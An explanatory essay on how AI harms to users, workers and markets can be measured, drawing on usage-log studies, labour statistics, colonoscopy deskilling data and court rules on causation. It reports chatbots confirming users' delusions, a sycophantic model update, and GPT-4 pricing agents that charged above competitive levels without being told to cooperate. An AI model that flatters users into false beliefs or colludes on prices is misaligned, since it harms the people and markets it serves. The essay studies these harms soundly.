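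An A/B test could go further because it already assigns real users to different versions. If a company with 500 million weekly users gave an update to 1% of them, the test would include five million people, more than enough to detect a rise in insomnia from 5.0% to 5.1%. But companies usually run these tests too briefly and don't ask users about sleep. Keeping a comparison group on the old version for a year would make the test long enough, but people on the new version would be exposed to any harm it causes in the meantime.

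## What AI companies can see in their usage logs

Once a chatbot is released, its developer can study real users instead of simulated ones. The developer can easily use its logs to count the accounts still active at three in the morning. Finding out what people talked about is harder, because they send millions of messages a day and expect them to stay private.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

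*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to read user conversations. A model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other private details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. The system arranges thousands of these groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a broad heading such as writing and narrow it to a specific topic such as dark comedies.

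Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. OpenAI has also used AI to classify chats so that its researchers did not have to read them, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT’s most searched* (2025).

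This method can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

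An analyst using Clio would not find the insomnia without looking for it. The late-night conversations would be spread among groups about recipes, homework and relationships, and the analyst would have to think of sorting them by hour. In the ordinary version of Clio, the minimum group size could also hide a harm that affects only a few people. Tamkin and colleagues caution that analysts cannot use Clio to prove a behaviour is absent, and that it covers only what people write, not what they do afterwards.

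### One week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could weaken people's judgement. The study covered 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those of little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated three kinds of distortion in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the paper's results with the rates of severe distortion in Anthropic's summary of the study.

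| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the chatbot on right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The severe rates measure potential for harm. A conversation counted if it could have distorted the user's judgement, and nobody contacted users to find out whether it had. The last column is based on what users wrote in the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Some users adopted a conspiracy theory and then ended relationships or confronted people. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and later said they regretted it.

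Sharma and colleagues think the last column is probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so. But they had only a handful of positive examples for checking this part of the classification, so the column could also include false alarms.

The model's main ratings exactly matched a person's labels in 74% of 50 conversations and were within one level in 96%. That is good agreement for such a subjective judgement, but small errors matter when the outcome is rare. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If the model rated one in ten of those moderate conversations as severe, the mistakes would make up about half of its severe ratings. In a separate check, the screening model made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

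The study also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an authority over one's life in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each condition. But the same model rated both the conditions and the potential for distortion from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

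About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company could therefore report a falling rate because the mix of topics had changed, without making anyone safer. If the number of software conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the rate of severe reality distortion would fall from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 1,800, but almost the same number of people would be affected.

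### Why satisfied users are not reassuring

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. This is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases.

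Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. A company that waits for complaints would hear from someone who regrets sending an angry message, but probably not from someone who now believes the neighbours are spies. Training on such ratings could also make the problem worse, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change the rate of disempowering responses.

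The ratings also provided a longer record, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers used the same classification throughout, so a change of method can't explain the increase. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, since the rate also rose within those topics.

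But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose that in one month users rate 50 troubling conversations and 950 others, many of them to complain about wrong answers. If a better model eliminates 450 of those complaints, the troubling share rises from 5% to 9%, although the number of troubling conversations is still 50. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain it, and they don't attribute it to any single cause.

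### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation does not show how many people are at risk. If every user had ten conversations a week, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean an average of 0.4 conversations per user per year with severe potential for reality distortion. If these occurred at random, about a third of users would have at least one. If they were concentrated among people who had 20 each, only 2% of users would be affected, but those people could be in serious trouble. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these two cases because they analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy.

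That is a serious gap for a slow harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of mental health harm associated with chatbots, and the median length of use was 12 months. The reports are not a representative sample and can't establish that the chatbots were responsible, but they suggest that a study of single conversations could miss most of what happened. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

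### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly users, rather than conversations, that showed possible signs of three problems. The newsletter Platformer noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them was about 1.2 million people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
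|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure in the first row is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI also warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will produce some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for suicidal planning, 400,000 of the 1.2 million flagged users would be false alarms.

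The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The same 1.2 million people could show signs of suicidal planning every week, or a different 1.2 million could each week, which would be 62 million in a year. The first pattern would suggest lasting distress, and the second would suggest brief crises. OpenAI could distinguish the two by following accounts for much longer than a week.

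None of these rates shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know what share of the same people would have been suicidal without it. If that share were 0.10%, there would be 400,000 more suicidal people each week because of ChatGPT. If it were 0.15%, ChatGPT would have no net effect, and if it were 0.20%, ChatGPT would be preventing 400,000 cases. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is consistent with all three. Researchers can't get this share from the logs, because people who don't use ChatGPT leave no messages to classify.

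OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. The estimate measures what the model wrote, not how its users fared, though better replies may well have helped people. What counts as a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### What companies added in 2026

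In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test of how models respond in realistic mental health conversations, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Like the GPT-5 estimate, it measures the models' replies. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Multiplying that number by the 2025 rates would give a poor estimate of how many users are in distress now, because the users and the model have changed. OpenAI had warned that its own later measurements might not be comparable with those rates.

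The company also reported that month that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Both figures are useful measures of exposure, but the second is more relevant to slow harm because the average can be low even if a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily.

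OpenAI added that nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break. It presented this as a sign that its measures were working, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. But many long chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random sample of equally long chats.

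### What the logs leave out

Even a complete log covers only part of a person's life. It might show that a user was typing at 3 a.m., but not whether she worked night shifts, had a new baby or slept until noon. If she tells the chatbot that she is exhausted, the company learns something about her sleep, but exhausted users who never mention it look healthy in the logs.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) shows how little people may reveal about their mental health. It matched participants' ChatGPT histories with a depression questionnaire. Mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among the 195 people with high scores, compared with 3.1% among the 571 with lower scores. The groups clearly differ, but even the high scorers talked mostly about other subjects. The questionnaire asked about the previous two weeks, so the comparison can't show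 whether depression led to the conversations or followed them.

People also use chatbots from different companies. If someone talks to one until midnight and another until three, each company sees only part of the night. A company's figures can also leave out some of its own products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes the company's business and education plans. Nobody has central logs for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. If a company monitored its users more closely, those with the most to hide might move to one of these models, and the company's figures would improve even if the harm continued.

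People who stop using a product can distort the figures as well. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users tell a chatbot that they are sleeping badly, and 200 of them then quit. If nothing else changes, the share with poor sleep falls from 5.0% to 3.1%, even if nobody is sleeping better. The company can see that those 200 people stopped using their accounts, but not whether they felt better, switched to a competitor or became too ill to continue.

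### Privacy and independent access

A company could learn much more by following the same users for years, but it would then hold a detailed history of their fears, relationships and illnesses. A hacker could steal these records, a court could demand them, and the company might use them for marketing. Summaries like Clio's are safer, though Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from them. Deleting old conversations also protects users, but it removes the baseline that a study of slow harm would need.

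Companies could avoid some of this conflict. To study sleep, a company could keep the number of minutes each consenting user was active after midnight and delete the text. Studying delusions would require more data, perhaps a monthly rating of each user's conversations on Sharma and colleagues' scale. Anthropic can already trace results to accounts when it investigates abuse, so the main obstacles to following volunteers over time are its privacy and retention rules, which it could change for them.

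Outsiders currently have to check companies' claims without the logs. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, did this in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on the same day as OpenAI's figures on teenagers. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts. When they discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, while Common Sense said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. So few test accounts can't show how often or how quickly real parents receive alerts, but OpenAI's logs could.

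Companies have reasons other than privacy to refuse access. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a firm's customers from its usage data, which discourages firms from publishing the data even when that would benefit the public. A company could instead run outsiders' methods on its own data. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat their study. Comparable figures from several chatbots would be valuable, but the public would still have to trust each company to choose the sample fairly and report bad results.

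Independent auditors could remove much of the need to trust the company. They would draw the sample themselves, work inside the company's secure systems and publish only totals, much as the Health Effects Institute's analysts worked with confidential records on air pollution. Such an audit could confirm that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, but it couldn't establish whether ChatGPT had contributed.

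Researchers need users' permission to study effects on health. The study of ChatGPT histories and depression shows that researchers can already link conversations to a health measure. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) did something similar for companion apps, grouping users by depression, anxiety and loneliness. Outside researchers also examined real chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which notes that the course of long conversations remains understudied. People who volunteer their logs may differ from those who don't, and the heaviest users may be the least willing to share theirs.

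A larger version could detect even the insomnia. If one in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users agreed to share their hours of use and answer questions about sleep, the study would have 1.2 million participants. It would also need to include people who rarely or never use chatbots at night, and to keep asking participants about sleep after they closed their accounts.

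## Looking for AI effects in population statistics

Statistical agencies, payroll firms and medical databases already hold years of records on jobs, prices and health, so researchers can search them for effects of AI without needing a company's logs. The usual method is to predict what a figure would have been without AI and compare the prediction with what happened:

excess = observed − expected

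During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists projected deaths from earlier years and counted how many more people had died. This method is attractive for deniable harms because nobody has to establish why any particular person died. But the excess includes the effect of everything that changed after those earlier years. Researchers can attribute it to AI only if they can rule out the other changes, which is easiest when AI leaves a trace that nothing else would.

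### Words that reveal AI use

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. By combining many such words, they estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

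They also repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word had exceeded its predicted share of abstracts by more than one percentage point. Several did during the pandemic, but these were topic words, such as "coronavirus". Almost all the excess words in 2024 were stylistic, such as "crucial" and "notably". A new disease or research topic would not make authors in unrelated fields suddenly prefer the same stylistic words, so AI is a convincing explanation.

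The 13.5% is a minimum, partly because some AI-edited abstracts would have contained the telltale words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allowed for this. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection, compared with a predicted 33%. Only the other 67% could have gained the word through AI editing, so

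minimum share edited with AI = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

Holzwarth and colleagues used many words and the full text of papers to estimate that 89% of papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. The estimate becomes less reliable each year, because some people pick up words common in AI writing from reading them and others deliberately avoid them. They think these changes in people's own writing are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by AI.

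These figures measure exposure to AI rather than harm from it. The word "crucial" could appear in a paper whether the author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar or to invent the results. Estimated use in 2025 was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are, which suggests that many authors wanted help with the language. To find out whether AI made the papers worse, researchers would need to measure something like errors or retractions. Few harms carry a distinctive sign of AI involvement, as the papers do in their vocabulary. For example, a case of insomnia caused by a chatbot looks like any other.

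### Missing white-collar jobs

The US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how the report extended the employment trend from 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs today. The actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

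The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. When people retire or resign and their employers don't replace them, employment falls without anyone losing a job. This harm is unusually easy to deny because the people who might have filled those jobs never see them advertised and, unlike laid-off workers, don't know which employer to question.

The prediction is the weak part of the estimate, because it extends the old path for almost seven years and through a pandemic. If white-collar employment would have grown by about 210,000 fewer jobs a year than that path implies, there would be no gap to explain. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Its figures on job advertisements point more specifically to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below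 its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. RAISE US promotes retraining for workers affected by AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This gives it a stake in the subject, but is no reason to doubt the job counts.

A better comparison would use workers who live in the same economy but do work that AI affects less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made one with records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. If the exposed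 group had kept pace, its employment would be higher, and the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Like the missing white-collar jobs, it came mainly from reduced hiring. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, so a general slump in the exposed occupations is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Among the young, the falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

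A general slowdown in hiring could affect young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) makes this argument about a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms dismiss few people but create few openings. Another St. Louis Fed article, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to AI-related changes in labor demand.

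Interest rates are the most prominent rival explanation. The US central bank raised them by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. *The Trouble with Timing* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that young people's employment fell too early for AI to be the main cause. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the turning point came months before ChatGPT's release, and identifies Iscenko and Curto Millet as economists at Google.

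This is a good objection to blaming AI for the early part of the fall, but a weaker one for the later part, because the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested several rival explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

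| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Payroll records can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because highly exposed occupations tend to employ graduates and the least exposed ones employ few. With all three adjustments, the estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that there is no gap.

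During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and by November 2022 it had fallen back to its old level. It has since dropped about another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom can't explain this later drop unless it would have pushed employment below where it was before the boom.

The more serious problem is that other data show a much smaller gap. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, and the study overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points and not statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the research, adds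 that estimates which allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that provides the official US unemployment rate. They focused on June to August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is almost 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

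This result may be compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The household survey is also small. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, the smallest rise in unemployment it could reliably detect would be between 3 and 4 percentage points.

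The evidence supports a fall in the hiring of young people for exposed work, at least at the firms ADP serves, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of AI's share of that fall, so the 1.5 million missing jobs shouldn't be treated as a count of jobs lost to AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would help researchers estimate that share, though a firm may buy AI because it already planned to hire fewer people. A software company with a waiting list could avoid that problem by admitting customers in random order and comparing the hiring of earlier and later customers over the next two years. If those admitted first hired fewer juniors than the rest, interest rates could not explain the difference, because everyone on the list would face the same rates.

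### Doctors who work without AI again

Colonoscopy provides a direct measure of doctors' skill. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals record the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher detection rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a system that points out possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 such examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained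 after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

The study compared the centres with their own records from three months earlier. That removes many differences between hospitals, but it can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed at the same time. The main rival explanation is a change in the patients. Suppose doctors normally find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk ones. The share of high-risk patients would then have to drop from 54% to 30% to produce the whole fall. A change that large should be visible in the records, but a smaller one could explain part of the result. Seasonal variation is also possible, because the study compared different parts of the year.

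The review's search found no other direct evidence on what happens to doctors' skills when they stop using AI after getting used to it. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, set out to compare doctors with different levels of experience. It used a measure from Norway's national endoscopy registry, the share of examinations that find a growth at least 5 millimetres across. Such a registry can supply the control group that the Polish study lacked. If detection without AI fell at centres that had adopted it but held steady over the same months at centres that had not, season and national trends could not explain the difference. Another test would be to remove the AI for a few months, since lost skill should return with practice, while a change in the patients would not reverse because the AI was gone.

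Patients might not be worse off overall even if doctors were proven to have lost skill, because randomised trials have found that AI raises detection while it is switched on. Studies of everyday practice have been less encouraging. The net effect depends on how often doctors work without AI. If a hospital used AI in 90% of examinations, a 6-point fall in the detection rate in the other 10% would lower the overall rate by only 0.6 points, and a modest benefit from the AI would hide that.

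If the hospital used AI in every examination, its statistics would no longer show the doctors' loss of skill. Managers would find out how much skill the doctors had lost only when the AI system failed. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors do a small random sample of examinations without AI each month, if the patients agreed and a second doctor could check the results.

### Petrol prices in Germany

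The best-known evidence of software raising prices across a whole market predates chatbots. Pricing programs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on the stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost. Their price data was unusually good because German law requires stations to report every price change to a public database.

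The researchers had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing behaviour. A manager who sets prices by hand makes a few changes a day and may take hours to respond to a competitor, while a program can make many small changes and respond within minutes. They therefore tested each station for structural breaks (dates when a series abruptly starts to behave differently) in how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures broke at about the same time.

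Among adopting stations, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins changed only if both adopted. The increase was 28% in a 2020 version of the study, and it began about a year after the second station adopted. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, and those who did could attribute the increase to oil prices.

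The two stations would not have needed to agree on anything. Suppose each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500 over a ten-hour day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 800 litres an hour until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents.

| Rival matches the cut after | Earnings that day | Compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|
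| 8 hours | €592 | +€92 |
| 30 minutes | €412 | −€88 |

Cutting prices is profitable if a competitor is slow to respond, but loses money if it responds quickly. Pricing programs that experiment with prices can learn this from their own sales records. Once both competitors' programs have learned it, both sellers have reason to keep prices high. This learning takes time, which would fit the year's delay.

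The comparison between stations with and without competitors is strong evidence against the main rival explanation, that the software predicted demand better. Better prediction should also have helped stations without competitors, but their margins did not rise. Stations might also have adopted the software because local conditions were already changing, so Assad and colleagues used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. A head office's decision is unlikely to depend on one town. Another weakness is that the adoption dates were inferred from changes in how stations set their prices, which a new manager could also cause. Every station wrongly counted as an adopter would tend to make the estimated effect smaller. Sales records from the software's suppliers would correct those errors.

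It is harder to tell whether the programs learned to keep prices high or merely reacted so fast that price cuts stopped being worthwhile. Researchers could check how a program responds when a rival station lowers its price. A program that had learned to punish price cuts would undercut the station for a while and then raise its price again, whereas one that only matched cuts would never go below the station's price.

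Newer evidence comes mostly from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other. The agents soon charged more than competing sellers normally would, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. This shows that general-purpose models can do this, but not that they have raised prices in any real market. To find out whether they have, researchers would need detailed price records like Germany's and a way of telling which sellers use such agents.

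### What people can report

Researchers have to survey people to measure outcomes that no database records, such as loneliness or trust. A survey that repeats the same questions for years can detect changes, because its early rounds provide a baseline from before a product spread. If it follows the same people, it can also show whether those who started using AI changed more than those who didn't. Participants don't need to suspect a cause, and it is better not to ask them for one.

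In a 2026 survey, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or similar advancement. The answers are evidence against mass layoffs, and the payroll data also show no widespread displacement. But the survey can't measure reduced hiring, because an applicant can't know that a company would have had two more vacancies without AI. The 3% figure may also be too low or too high, since workers may not know why an employer cut their job, and employers may find it convenient to blame AI.

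The choice of question can also determine who counts as unemployed. Official US unemployment figures generally include only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking, which raised the unemployment rate of recent graduates by almost two percentage points. They still found no significant increase in 2026, but a survey that counted only active jobseekers could have missed people who had given up looking.

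People may not report a change because they haven't noticed it. Doctors in the Polish study performed an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after it arrived. At that volume, a 6-percentage-point fall in detection means each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients. That difference is too small for doctors to notice, so they could honestly have told researchers that AI hadn't made them worse at their job.

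Slow changes can also alter the standard by which people judge themselves. If everyone in an office gradually sleeps worse over three years, someone who gets six hours may still call that normal. Asking people how well they sleep compared with others would then show no change. Asking how many nights in the past week they lay awake for more than half an hour would be more likely to reveal the decline, and a wearable sleep tracker would not rely on their memory.

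## Individual cases and proof of cause in court

Population statistics can show that a harm exists without identifying anyone it happened to. A court, however, starts with one injured person and has to decide who, if anyone, is responsible. Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. Someone who sued over her insomnia would have to prove that late-night chatbot use can cause insomnia and that it caused hers.

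In the United States a judge can end a case on either point by ruling that the claimant's experts used unreliable methods. Parents who blamed autism and ADHD on Tylenol taken in pregnancy lost on general causation. The judge called their experts well qualified but excluded their testimony, partly because the epidemiological studies disagreed with each other, according to Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping*. The claimant in *Engilis v. Monsanto* lost on specific causation because his expert, who blamed a weedkiller for his leukaemia, had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

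### The probability of causation

Epidemiologists can turn a relative risk (RR) into a rough answer about one person. For every case that would have occurred without the exposure, there are RR cases with it, so RR − 1 of them are extra. If nothing else distinguishes the claimant from other exposed people who fell ill, then

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her account is more likely than not, which means a probability above one half. The formula gives a probability that high only when the relative risk is above 2.

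| Exposure | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| The invented chatbot, all users | 1.02 | 2% |
| Air in the dirtiest of the six cities | 1.26 | 21% |
| Vioxx, standard dose | 1.5 | 33% |
| The civil threshold | 2 | 50% |
| The invented chatbot, susceptible users only | 3 | 67% |
| Vioxx, high dose | 3.6 | 72% |

In 1982, a US court applied this reasoning to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. It held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof. But courts disagree on the rule. In litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, an appeals court rejected a trial judge's use of it. Both rulings appear in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer*, a list from a legal blog.

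Applied strictly, the rule would mean the chatbot company owed nothing. If all 5.1 million users with insomnia sued, all of them would lose, because each would have only a 2% chance of being someone whose insomnia the chatbot caused. Yet the company would have caused 100,000 cases. The rule can also make a company pay too much. If the harm fell only on one million susceptible users, 150,000 of them would develop insomnia and all of those could win, although 50,000 would have had insomnia anyway.

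The federal judge Jack Weinstein wrote in the 1980s that a regulatory agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it is the cause is very low, whereas a court needs a probability above 50% (quoted in Tortini, *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases*, 2014).

### Why the formula can be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the formula counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill anyway by making them ill sooner. Suppose the chatbot causes the 100,000 extra cases and also makes insomnia start several months early for half of the other 5 million people. The yearly total would still be 5.1 million, so the formula would still give 2%. But the chatbot would have caused or hastened insomnia in 2.6 million people, 51% of everyone with the condition.

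Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) responds that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after first exposure. In this example, that would probably expose the early cases, because insomnia would surge in the first months. This method would not help if the chatbot caused insomnia in 300,000 people while preventing it in 200,000 others over the same period. The formula would again give 2%, although the chatbot had caused 5.9% of the cases.

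So even with an unbiased relative risk, the formula gives only a minimum probability. A company can't use a relative risk of 1.02 to prove that it probably didn't harm a particular user. But the claimant has to prove that it did, and she can't do that just by arguing that the true probability might be higher. She would need evidence about herself, such as years of good sleep before she started using the chatbot, or studies of people with a similar history.

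### Legal ways around the problem

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. The daughters had developed cancer or other abnormalities years later. They knew which drug had harmed them, but many companies had sold it, and few families could still show whose pills they had bought. The court allowed the daughters to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 20% of the market would pay 20% of each award, so over many cases its total payments should roughly match the harm it did.

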